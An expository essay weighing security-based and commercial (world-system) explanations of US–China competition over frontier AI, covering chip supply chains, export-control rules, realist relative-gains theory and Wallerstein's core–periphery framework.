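# Security and commercial explanations of the competition between states over frontier AI

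## What states compete over in frontier AI, and what needs explaining

The competition between states over frontier AI is chiefly between the United States and China. They compete over the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and the advanced chips needed to train and run them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that leaders in both countries regard chips and AI as critical to their economies, security and standing in the world. Since 2018 the US government has tightened limits on the chip technology that Chinese firms may buy, although it loosened some of them in 2025. China has responded with limits on minerals that chipmakers and data-centre builders elsewhere depend on. Meanwhile, private companies design most of the chips, own most of the data centres and train most of the models, and they do so to make money.

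Scholars disagree about how these facts fit together. State-centric accounts treat states as actors with aims of their own, above all security, which firms serve or obstruct. World-system accounts treat states and firms as parts of one capitalist world economy, in which competition for profit shapes the rivalry between states. The disagreement matters in practice because an agreement that reassures both governments might calm a contest driven by fear of the other side's weapons, but it would not remove the cause of a contest over who earns the profits of a leading industry.

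### Models, compute and chips

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are American examples, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI are among their Chinese competitors. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

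Training and running an AI model both take computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at about 103,000 units at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million for the later figure. With one million units, a developer could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time.

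OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud firms, which own data centres and sell access to them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Ownership figures understate how much computing power Chinese developers can use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total and credits rented compute to the cloud firm that owns it, so a Chinese company renting a data centre in Malaysia adds nothing to China's count. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

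The data centres depend on a chain of suppliers, and at several stages very few companies can do the work. Nvidia designs the chips that most cloud firms buy. Google is the large exception, since about three quarters of its compute comes from chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Nvidia outsources manufacturing, mainly to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, puts TSMC's share of production of the most advanced chips at an estimated 92 per cent, though this rests partly on data from 2021. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. ASML has a de facto monopoly, and its machines contain critical American components.

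An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, hold roughly 85 per cent of that market and the American company Micron holds the rest.

China has domestic companies at most of these stages, but they work at a smaller scale and behind the leading edge. Huawei, which designs AI chips, and the manufacturer SMIC have built factories for the 7-nanometre generation. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity in newer generations alone is more than eleven times as large. China is stronger in raw materials. It is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, including the rare earths used in magnets for motors and chipmaking tools.

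The United States, its allies and China can therefore all hurt one another, though unequally. Späth argues that the United States can press the Netherlands to refuse export licences because ASML needs American parts and the Dutch need American protection, while China's control over rare earths does not depend on another country in the same way.

### How an export control works

An export control is a government rule that forbids a sale or transfer abroad or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter has to determine first whether the agency has jurisdiction over an item, and then whether the particular sale needs a licence. News reports often confuse the two questions. Under the agency's *Part 734*, the regulation that defines its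 jurisdiction, being subject to that jurisdiction does not by itself mean that a sale needs a licence.

American export-control jurisdiction covers American-made goods anywhere in the world and everything located in the United States, with some exceptions such as published information. It also covers foreign goods if controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent for most destinations, including China. For certain chipmaking machines bound for China the threshold is zero, so a single American chip inside a Dutch or Japanese machine can bring the whole machine under American law.

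Whether a sale then needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), before the agency widened its rules in November 2026, sellers of the most advanced AI chips already needed licences to sell to about forty countries and to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated. Officials may weigh an application case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which in practice comes close to a ban. A government can therefore tighten or loosen a control without rewriting it.

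The Entity List, often called the trade blacklist, names foreign companies and people whose activities the US government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy, or likely to become so. Restrictions vary by entry. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* describes one round of additions in which sellers needed a licence for every item under the agency's jurisdiction, and applications faced a presumption of denial. Because the list identifies its targets by name, a business may escape the restrictions when it is sold. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese consortium in 2020, the agency did not list the new owner's company, and Honor could again deal with American suppliers.

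The most far-reaching instrument is the foreign-direct-product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List designs an AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The chip contains no American parts and never passes through the United States, but the factory uses machines that are products of specified American technology. If one of these machines, which can include testing equipment, is essential to making the chip, the chip can fall under American jurisdiction. The factory then needs an American licence to deliver it if the buyer's entry on the list carries the relevant designation and the factory knows who the buyer is.

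The US government used a version of this rule against Huawei in 2020 and has since applied it to other Chinese chip designers. China has drafted a similar rule. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that it would require licences for foreign-made magnets, and products derived from them, with as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese-origin dysprosium or terbium, two rare earths. It then postponed the requirement for a year under a trade truce. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce such a rule at scale, but thinks the threat of selective enforcement may be enough to influence other governments.

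### Three questions in one

People who ask whether this rivalry can be explained apart from commercial incentives may be asking any of three questions, and the same evidence can support answering yes to one and no to another.

*Were security motives enough to produce the policies?* This question concerns particular decisions, such as a ban on chip sales. Security motives were enough if officials would have imposed the ban even with no commercial gain from it, though they may also have had commercial motives.

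*Do states set their aims independently of firms?* The evidence is in how a government reached its decision: who proposed the measure, whose information officials relied on, and who gave way when officials and companies disagreed. A government might act independently and still care mostly about money, because officials can decide for themselves that their country should lead a profitable industry. It might also talk only about security after companies have persuaded it which threats to fear. This second possibility is plausible in AI because, as Segal observes, the leading developers understand their technology better than regulators do.

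*Would the rivalry exist if firms had no stake in it?* This question is the hardest to answer because nobody can observe a world in which they have none. The history of nuclear physics and spaceflight offers a little evidence. Public money drove the early development of both, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed fiercely in them, so great powers can compete over a technology without companies leading the way. But companies paid for most of frontier AI's development in the hope of profit, and without them there might be much less to compete over.

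Suppose officials in Washington banned chip sales purely out of fear of the Chinese military, against the wishes of every American company. Security concerns would have been enough to produce the ban, and the state would have acted on its own judgement. Yet the AI models that gave rise to their fear might exist only because companies expected to earn money from them.

### Which cases can tell the accounts apart

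Official statements do little to show whether states compete over frontier AI for security or commercial reasons. The Congressional Research Service describes the US controls as an effort to slow China's military use of advanced technology and to sustain American leadership in chips and AI. The second aim could serve commercial interests as well as military ones. Companies also use security arguments. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that when the Commerce Department defended new chip rules on national security grounds in January 2025, Nvidia replied that the rules would do nothing for American security.

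What governments do is better evidence, but it can distinguish the commercial explanation from the security one only when profit and security favor opposite decisions. The grid below sorts four policies of an imaginary country whose companies lead in AI chips.

| | Raises home firms' profits | Lowers home firms' profits |
|---|---|---|
| **Strengthens security** | A subsidy for a chip factory at home | A ban on selling the best chips to a rival, which costs the leading chip designer a fifth of its sales |
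| **Weakens security** | A licence for that designer to sell chips that the rival's army will use | A tariff on chipmaking machines that home factories need and can only buy from an ally |

The subsidy is uninformative because a government that cared only about security would probably grant it, and so would one that cared only about profit. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that either government would grant it nine times out of ten. Seeing the subsidy then leaves an observer as unsure as before. Now suppose the security-minded government would impose the ban eight times out of ten and the profit-minded government two times out of ten. An observer who started at even odds and saw the ban should think the security explanation four times as likely as the other. The licence to sell to the rival's army would move the odds the other way. A decision to drop the ban after the chip designer complained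 would too, so the evidence should also include measures a government considered and rejected. Neither motive explains the tariff, so one would look for a mistake, an election promise or a quarrel between ministries.

Real policies are harder to place on the grid. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, repeatedly argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States. Some who share his view expect Chinese companies to become more reliant on American suppliers, while opponents expect the sales to fill gaps that China cannot yet fill itself. If Huang is right, a profitable sale also serves security and so falls in the uninformative corner of the grid. The fair way to classify a decision is by what officials believed its effects would be, though this is often hard to establish. A ban that later backfires may still have come from fear.

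Another difficulty is that commercial interests differ between companies. Chip sellers and toolmakers want as many customers as possible. China took 41 per cent of the machines that ASML sold in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, so stricter controls cost ASML revenue directly. An American model developer sells no chips, and may gain if its Chinese competitors cannot get enough of them. For cloud firms, the effect of controls can depend on where they have their headquarters. The rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if they meet reporting requirements, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) notes. Other things equal, that favours an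 American cloud firm in Malaysia over a local one, while Nvidia faces more paperwork for its local customers. Google designs chips, rents out compute and trains frontier models, so its own interests may conflict.

China is divided in the same way. Its leading developers complain that they lack compute, while its toolmakers have prospered as Chinese factories turn away from foreign suppliers. According to Rhodium Group, the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by an average of 36 per cent a year in the seven quarters after mid-2024, while their five largest foreign competitors' sales in China shrank by 3 per cent a year.

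A ban that hurts Nvidia is weaker evidence for the security explanation than it looks, because American developers might have gained from it, and a government might sacrifice one company's sales to protect a whole industry's later profits. The ban is strong evidence against a commercial explanation only if no other powerful group of firms stood to gain and officials didn't expect it to protect the industry's later profits.

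## The statecentric account of the rivalry

The state-centric account starts from the fact that no government stands above the United States and China. A company can sue a supplier that cheats it, but a government has no comparable recourse if another government cheats or attacks it. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who gave this idea its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), called this absence of a common authority anarchy. Anarchy in this sense is compatible with long periods of calm. It requires each state to rely on self-help, which means providing for its own security because it can't count on anyone else to do so.

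On this account, two governments can become rivals even if both want only to live in peace. Neither can know whether the other will still want peace in ten years, under a different leader and with better weapons, so each watches what the other could do as well as what it says it will do. Waltz borrowed this reasoning from economics. A firm that ignores its costs goes out of business whatever its owner intended, and the surviving firms come to resemble one another. Waltz thought that states that neglect their security suffer in a similar way, and that other states learn from their example.

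Self-help can make every state less safe by creating a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition applies to data centres, because a developer can use the same chips to train a model that finds flaws in its own country's software or one that finds them in another country's, and a satellite photograph of the building won't show which.

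### Why a state might refuse a profitable sale

Waltz and Joseph Grieco, a fellow realist (a scholar who explains world politics by states' search for power and security), explained why trade may not soften the dilemma even though both sides gain from it. Open University teaching material discusses both in explaining why states care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival. Grieco argued that a state's security rests on its capabilities relative to those of others, so any relative loss is a threat. Waltz held that even large gains for both sides will not produce cooperation while each fears how the other will use its share. He also thought that states worry about coming to depend on others through trade.

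In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco put the first worry into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the weight it gives to the gap between the two gains. A state that cared only about its own gain would have a k of zero. Grieco assumed that k is always above zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip sale is worth 10 to the United States and 15 to China. The formula then gives U = 10 − 5k. If k is 1, U is 5 and the US government allows the sale. If k is 2, U is zero. If k is 3, U is −5, and the government refuses a sale that would have earned the country 10. In general, when the rival gains more, the government refuses once k exceeds its own country's gain, V, divided by the gap between the two countries' gains.

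Grieco expected k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the matter concerns security, and when the partner can easily convert its gain into other kinds of power. By this reasoning, k should be high for AI chips sold to China and much lower for the same chips sold to Britain. A chip company earns the same from either buyer, so a government that treats them differently is responding to something other than the seller's revenue.

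Under the formula, concern about the gap can also make a government more willing to sell. If China gained only 4 from the sale, U would be 10 + 6k, which rises as officials put more weight, k, on the gap.

Some of Grieco's colleagues thought he had made the problem too general. Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses a deal to hold back one partner may fall behind all the others that keep trading. Robert Powell argued that relative gains matter when a state could use its gain to attack with acceptable losses, and otherwise much less. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, an exchange among the three, Grieco replied that Snidal had used assumptions that let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had left out other reasons for caring about relative gains.

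Snidal's objection applies only weakly to frontier AI because two countries are well ahead of the rest, though foreign suppliers might still take up sales that American companies have to refuse. Powell's condition matters more. Officials have reason to monitor chip sales closely if they think AI could let one side use force with little loss to itself, but they have little reason to give up the revenue if they think of AI as better office software.

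### Krasner's test of state autonomy

In *Defending the National Interest* (1978), Stephen Krasner looked for evidence that governments act on aims of their own by studying American policy towards companies that invested in oil, rubber and other raw materials abroad. He defined the national interest as the consistent set of objectives pursued by central decision makers, mainly the White House and the State Department. To test state autonomy, a state's ability to set aims and carry them out against the wishes of powerful firms, he looked for cases in which officials and companies wanted different things and examined whether the officials held to their policy.

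Many of Krasner's cases could not separate the explanations because officials and companies wanted the same thing. In the 1920s, for example, the US government and the rubber company Firestone both wanted American plantations in Liberia. Disputes over foreign governments' seizure of property from American companies were more useful because officials and companies sometimes disagreed. Woodrow Wilson rejected private appeals in 1919 for troops to protect American interests in Mexico. In 1966 Lincoln Gordon, an assistant secretary of state, relaxed economic sanctions against Peru while Exxon's managers still wanted strong pressure. Across the cases, Krasner found that officials consistently put general foreign policy first, secure supplies second, and competitive markets and low prices third.

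In the 1940s the US government tried and failed to buy Aramco, the American-owned company that held the oil concession in Saudi Arabia. Officials could usually refuse companies' requests, but they struggled when they needed companies to do something or when a decision had to go through Congress.

Export controls suit a government with this pattern of strengths. The Commerce Department can refuse a licence without the seller's cooperation and usually without a new law. Officials would need a private developer's help, or new powers, to make it train a different model or train one more slowly. Krasner's findings therefore suggest that Washington could act quite independently of companies on chip sales, but much less so on how they build AI.

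Krasner thought his evidence counted strongly against the idea that companies dictate policy. He found it harder to rule out the Marxist view that a state may override particular firms while still serving the long-run conditions of profit, but two episodes persuaded him against it. The attempt to buy Aramco violated private property, though workers had not pressed for it and business had no clear long-term need for it. And American leaders pursued anticommunism in Vietnam with so little regard for costs and results that they damaged their own society, which is hard to describe as serving capitalism. He conceded that someone could dismiss the Aramco plan as an aberration.

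If the US government kept a ban on AI chip sales despite Nvidia's objections, that would be evidence against direct corporate control of policy under Krasner's test. The Marxist view could still be right if officials expected the ban to protect American industry's later profits.

### How fear of Chinese firms grew

In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2022) argue that rich countries turned against Chinese companies in the later 2010s, after welcoming their money for years, because of a security dilemma. They trace the dilemma to economic policy inside China.

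After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, Chinese leaders worried about China's dependence on exports. Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance in 2013 made them worry about foreign technology as well. A member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering complained that Cisco had supplied nearly 80 per cent of the equipment in China's backbone network. The leadership responded by tightening its control over business. Laws passed from 2014 gave companies security duties, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. By 2018, 73 per cent of firms outside the state sector had a Communist Party cell. State funds also bought small stakes in private companies, and after the stock market crash of 2015 they held shares in half of all listed firms.

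Pearson and colleagues call the result party-state capitalism. They argue that Chinese leaders built it mainly because they feared for the survival of their regime. But foreign officials could no longer distinguish Chinese companies from the Chinese state, so they started to treat the companies' purchases and products as possible weapons.

Chip deals show how quickly this happened. In 2015 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers, approved the sale of two American chip designers to Chinese buyers, Integrated Silicon Solution for $640 million and OmniVision for $1.9 billion. In December 2016 President Obama blocked a Chinese purchase of the American business of Aixtron, a German supplier of chipmaking machines. It was only the third time a president had blocked a foreign acquisition since the committee's creation in 1975. The Treasury cited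 Chinese government funding for the bid. In 2018 Congress extended the reviews to some investments too small to give the investor control, and Chinese investment in American technology fell to almost nothing.

Other governments also became more cautious about Chinese technology. Britain, Germany and France at first let Huawei bid for work on their 5G mobile networks, but in 2019 and 2020 many rich countries decided to exclude it. Each side treated the other's precautions as a reason to take more of its own. Shortly after the American reform of 2018, Xi Jinping remarked that if other countries blocked access to leading technology, self-reliance "is not a bad thing".

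Pearson and colleagues then consider whether companies with something to gain drove the backlash. Much of American business opposed it. The head of the US chip industry's association warned that losing the Chinese market, which provided about a third of the industry's revenue, would be disastrous. Venture capitalists opposed tighter investment reviews before Congress, and in 2021 the American Chamber of Commerce in China opposed decoupling, the separation of the two economies. Struggling industries had earlier opposed Chinese takeovers, as had firms that complained of unequal access to China's market. But Dustin Tingley and his co-authors, who studied takeover bids from 1999 to 2014, found that this opposition seldom led to government action.

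In *From Complementarity to Rivalry*, Medeiros and Trebat criticise such work as too state-centric and summarise its argument as being that corporations were too divided to form a united front against China. Pearson and colleagues do say that firms' interests vary, but they put more weight on the fact that American business on balance opposed decoupling, and on the spread of similar measures across many countries and industries.

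The change between 2015 and 2016 is the most persuasive part of this evidence, because American chip companies did not acquire a new commercial interest within a year. The evidence about business opinion is weaker, because a chamber of commerce can oppose a general break with China while some of its members are glad to see one Chinese competitor shut out. Pearson and colleagues also limit their argument to conflicts that involve security concerns, and treat the trade war that began in 2018 as mostly a dispute about unfair competition. That limit is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes many of the cases in which companies' interests probably mattered most.

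Pearson and colleagues compare China with Japan. In the 1980s Americans feared that Japan, an ally, would overtake them in critical industries, and some legislators wanted to review any foreign takeover that affected "essential commerce". Congress dropped the phrase and limited the reviews to national security. Pearson and colleagues infer that economic fear alone did not produce the institutional response later directed at China. Medeiros and Trebat point out, however, that the United States did put commercial pressure on Japan, using the threat of sanctions in 1986 to make it restrain its chip exports and reserve a fifth of its home market for foreign producers.

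### Superintelligence and the threat of sabotage

Pearson and colleagues wrote before frontier AI became central to the rivalry. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend the reasoning to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. Like Waltz, they start from the premise that states compete because no central authority protects them, even when they have no wish to dominate.

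Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI will change both the economic and the military basis of power. If AI agents can do the work of skilled staff, a country's output will depend on how capable its models are and how many chips it has to run them. Chips would then give a country the economic advantage that a large, educated population used to give it. They also fear that superintelligence would speed up every kind of weapons research at once. For instance, a country that could find all of its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers might no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation.

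A rival therefore has reason to fear a superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, the rival may be at the winner's mercy, and if the developers lose control of the system, the rival is in danger along with everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states may threaten to sabotage such a project before it is complete, by anything from covert cyber operations to physical attacks on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep that position stable, they propose that governments state in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see more of what happens inside those data centres.

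The firms' reasons for building AI hardly matter to this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues note that powerful corporations are already financing several projects aimed at superintelligence. A company may want only to sell subscriptions, but a foreign government has to consider what the model could do once the company's home government took an interest in it. The best state-centric reply to the point that the technology might not exist without commercial investment is that states may still be competing because of the danger, even if companies produced it.

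The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker. A missile launch is a distinct event that other governments can see, but a training run that might lead to superintelligence could look much like the large commercial runs that companies start all the time. A low threshold for sabotage would threaten normal business, while a government with a high threshold might act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that technical work alone cannot settle how to define such thresholds. The threat also depends on both governments taking superintelligence seriously, because officials who expect AI to do little more than improve factories have no reason to risk a war over a data centre.

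Their strategy also does not settle whether the United States should sell chips to China. It outlines chip controls mainly as a way to keep advanced hardware away from terrorists and small pariah states. For competition between the great powers, they stress making chips domestically.

### Denying chips or keeping the rival dependent

People who accept the statecentric account can still disagree about what to do. One security strategy is denial, which means keeping the best chips from the rival. The other is to sell the rival those chips to keep it dependent.

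The case for denying chips to China is that it has plenty of engineers and electricity but too few good chips, so each additional chip adds a lot to what its developers can do. If AI is about to become militarily decisive, delaying China by even a year or two could be worth a great deal of lost revenue.

The case for dependence is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will build their software around them. Chinese chipmakers then lose customers, along with the money and experience they need to improve, while Washington can still cut off supplies later. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose work Pearson and colleagues draw on, describe the use of important points in economic networks to coerce others as "weaponised interdependence". A threat to cut off supplies works only while the buyer needs them, so a ban loses that leverage once the buyer finds a substitute.

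As buyers, European governments have faced the same question. Pearson and colleagues report that European officials feared that reliance on Chinese network equipment would give Beijing political leverage. The European Union's guidance on 5G therefore tells member states to ensure that operators avoid major dependence on any single supplier.

Grieco's formula helps to show where the two strategies differ. The calculation above left out the possibility that a refusal drives the rival to build a chip industry. Suppose that a ban would bring the United States nothing and Chinese chipmakers a gain of 4. For the government with a k of 3, the ban is then worth 0 − 3 × 4, or −12. The sale was worth −5, so the government should allow it even though it fears China. If the ban would bring Chinese chipmakers a gain of only 1, it is worth −3 and the government should refuse the sale. The choice therefore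 depends on how fast Chinese companies can replace American chips, which Waltz's theory does not predict.

The theory suggests that dependence will be hard to maintain, because a state that must look after itself will try to escape it. China's State Council called integrated circuits a strategic technology in 2014, years before Washington restricted sales of AI chips. Chinese leaders would probably go on paying for a domestic industry whatever Washington sold them. Chinese AI companies, however, would often rather buy the better chip. Their interests differ from their government's when American chips are for sale, but a ban gives both a reason to back Chinese suppliers.

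Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's technology policy, questions what both strategies are trying to protect. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries overtake their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through the whole economy. This takes decades and depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on having the best laboratories. Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power, partly because it used machine tools across so many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and in important parts of the chip industry, but it failed to overtake the United States, where businesses made wider use of computers.

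If Ding is right, officials should measure how many Chinese factories, hospitals and offices use AI well, rather than how close China's best model is to America's. Denying China chips could still make sense, because a country needs them to run models as well as to train them, but controls aimed only at the frontier would miss companies that do useful work with cheaper models on older hardware. Keeping China dependent on American chips would also look less safe, because a China that ran its whole economy on them would be much richer and stronger despite its dependence. Ding sees the larger task as domestic, in education and in the adoption of AI by ordinary businesses.

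He therefore disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about how quickly AI could make a state more powerful. A lead of a few months matters little if power comes from decades of adoption, but it could be decisive if superintelligence arrives during those months and its owner can use it before anyone else catches up.

### Whether the account predicts anything

An account that can justify both a ban and a sale may seem to explain neither. Bashir and Zahid (2025) illustrate this problem in *Artificial Intelligence as New Capital*. They examine whether states seek relative gains from AI and find support in American chip controls and subsidies, and in China's home-grown models and digital currency, but they could probably have described almost any policy in the same way.

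One possible defence of Waltz is that he wanted to explain broad patterns, such as rivals balancing against each other, copying what works and avoiding dependence, and never promised to predict particular decisions. China's long effort to make its own chips fits those patterns well. But a theory limited to broad patterns does not explain why a government granted one licence and refused another.

A better reply is to treat the account as a claim about what changes officials' minds. Two doctors who both want a patient to recover may disagree about whether to operate. It is still possible to distinguish them from a doctor who wants the fee, because they will change their advice when the test results change and he will change his when the fee does. In the same way, security-minded officials may disagree about chip sales, but their decisions should follow their beliefs about the rival's strength.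 Several expectations follow:

- Evidence that the Chinese military is using American chips should lead to tighter controls, and evidence that Chinese companies can make equally good chips should weaken the case for denial. A fall in Nvidia's revenue should not change policy unless officials think it will slow American technology.
- Controls should depend on who the buyer is and what it could do with the chips. Allies should be able to buy what China cannot, even where the Chinese market is worth more.
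- Officials who believe that a ban is working should keep it when powerful companies complain.
- Chinese officials should put up with worse and more expensive domestic chips in order to escape dependence, and might discourage companies from buying American ones that Washington is willing to sell.

The statecentric account would be much less plausible if American officials approved a sale because a company asked them to or because the government wanted the money, even though they expected the sale to help China's military more than it helped the United States.

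Testing these expectations requires evidence of officials' beliefs that is independent of the decision itself, such as earlier internal assessments and testimony. An analyst who infers from a ban that officials feared China, but would have inferred from a sale that they were confident, has not tested the expectations. Even good evidence of officials' beliefs does not show where those beliefs came from, and some scholars argue that companies taught officials to fear China.

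## The world-system account of the rivalry

American officials may have learned from companies to fear China, or they may see a threat to a leading American industry as a threat to the country. The world-system account gives reasons to expect both, because it holds that governments and their countries' companies work together to compete for the most profitable kinds of production.

### One economy and many states

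Immanuel Wallerstein, an American sociologist, developed the account from the 1970s onwards. He started from what he called a world-economy, a single division of labour across many states, in which people under different governments depend on one another's work. Chase-Dunn's *Global Formation* (1989), an attempt to turn Wallerstein's histories into a more formal theory, dates the present world-economy to sixteenth-century Europe and Spanish America. By the end of the nineteenth century it covered the globe. The Roman and Chinese empires also had large economic networks, but a single government ruled each of them.

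Wallerstein thought that capitalists do better with many governments than with one. An owner who dislikes one country's taxes can invest in another, so governments have to keep down the price of their protection. The historian Frederic Lane, on whom Chase-Dunn draws, used the term "protection rent" for the extra profit a merchant earns by paying less for protection than a competitor does. In an invented example, a Venetian and a Genoese merchant each buy a cargo for 80 and sell it for 100. The Venetian pays 5 for tolls and naval escort and the Genoese pays 12, so the Venetian earns 15 and the Genoese earns 8. The difference of 7 is protection rent, which the Venetian earns thanks to his state.

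The largest profits come from goods that few companies can make. When many companies make the same thing, they undercut one another until little profit remains. Wallerstein ranked countries by their share of these two kinds of production. Core countries have most of the monopolised production, and peripheral countries have mostly the competitive kind. Semi-peripheral countries have a mixture, and their governments often push hard to move up.

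Companies need governments to keep such monopolies going. Governments grant patents, buy early products, pay subsidies and keep technology from foreigners. Even so, the monopolies gradually weaken as competitors learn the technique, prices fall and production moves to countries with lower wages. Core states and their companies therefore try to slow the spread of each leading industry while they look for the next one, and ambitious semi-peripheral states try to enter the industry before its profits disappear.

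Waltz and Wallerstein would both expect the United States to resist China's rise in AI chips, but for different reasons. If Waltz is right, Washington is protecting its safety, so it should worry much less about a trusted ally that makes equally good chips. If Wallerstein is right, Washington is protecting a source of income, so it would also resist an ally that took over the industry.

### One logic or two

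The sociologist Theda Skocpol objected in 1977 that Wallerstein had reduced politics to economics in two stages, first explaining a country's class structure by its opportunities in the world market, and then explaining its government's policies by the interests of the dominant class. Skocpol thought he had misread the history. Wallerstein expected strong states in the core, but the Dutch and the English, the most successful capitalists of the seventeenth century, had less centralised governments than the absolute monarchies of France and Spain.

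Skocpol argued in 1979 that states are first of all organisations that control territory and prepare for war with one another, and that capitalism did not create this military competition, although each has affected the other. Aristide Zolberg, a political scientist, made a similar criticism in 1981, calling strategic relations between states a missing link in Wallerstein's history. If Skocpol and Zolberg are right, Washington and Beijing would have some reason to compete over AI under any economic system.

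Christopher Chase-Dunn replied in a 1981 article, "Interstate System and Capitalist World-Economy: One Logic or Two?", and returned to the question in *Global Formation*. He thought the critics had defined capitalism too narrowly, as a purely economic process. In his view, the relations through which capitalists make profits include states and the competition between them. He therefore saw war and trade as two forms of one competition, each sustaining the other.

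He also responded to the point about weak core states. Capitalists want effective protection at low cost, so a strong state may be lean. In most years of the nineteenth century, Britain raised less revenue than France relative to its size, but it could quickly raise far more when it mobilised for war.

This reply broadens Wallerstein's theory without showing that it is better than Skocpol's. Chase-Dunn admitted that a theory with one logic and a theory with two should ideally lead to different expectations about events, and that his own argument was not yet clear enough to provide them. Wallerstein rejected the comparison altogether. Burch (1995), in *Invigorating World System Theory as Critical Theory*, quotes him as writing that it made "no epistemological sense whatsoever" to separate the logic of the world-economy from that of the interstate system. Burch noticed that world-system scholars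 still describe politics and economics as interdependent, which presupposes that the two are distinct.

Wallerstein's theory implies that whether security or profit drives the AI rivalry is a bad question. More useful answers come from scholars who use his theory to make narrower claims about particular industries, companies and dates.

### Chips as a monopolised industry

The chip industry fits Wallerstein's description of core production well. Sharma (2023), in *Assessing Core-Monopolization and the Possibilities for the Semi-Periphery in the World-System Today*, reports that core countries account for more than 87 per cent of the value added along the chip supply chain. American and European companies have 94 per cent of the market for design software and reusable circuit designs, where profits are high. China has 38 per cent of assembly, packaging and testing, the least profitable stage.

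The division between design and assembly began early. In 1963 the American chipmaker Fairchild kept design in Silicon Valley but began assembling devices at a plant in Hong Kong, where wages were so low that it could hire engineers to run its assembly lines. The plant made about 120 million devices in its first year.

Sharma compares chips with cars to show how a monopoly usually ends. Ford's Model T had 60 per cent of the world market in 1921. European and Japanese companies broke the American hold on the industry in the 1970s, and much of the manufacturing then moved to poorer countries. Europe, the United States and Japan made more than three quarters of the world's cars in 1997, but only half in 2009. Chipmaking has spread much less, partly because an advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars and each new generation of chips needs new machines.

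South Korea and Taiwan did enter core production. Sharma explains their success by what Wallerstein called promotion by invitation, in which favourable geopolitical conditions let a poorer country in. After the Second World War the United States wanted strong allies against communism, so it let Japanese companies use American technology. Japanese companies later passed technology on to South Korea, and in 1974 they supplied almost 85 per cent of the technology that the Korean electronics industry bought in.

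Sharma doubts that China will get the same treatment as South Korea and Taiwan, which together have less than one per cent of the world's people and are both junior partners of the United States. China and India have nearly 40 per cent by Sharma's count, while the core has never contained more than a fifth. Sharma argues that raising both countries to core wages would require either much lower living standards in the present core or much harsher exploitation elsewhere, and concludes that their entry into the core is largely unfeasible under capitalism.

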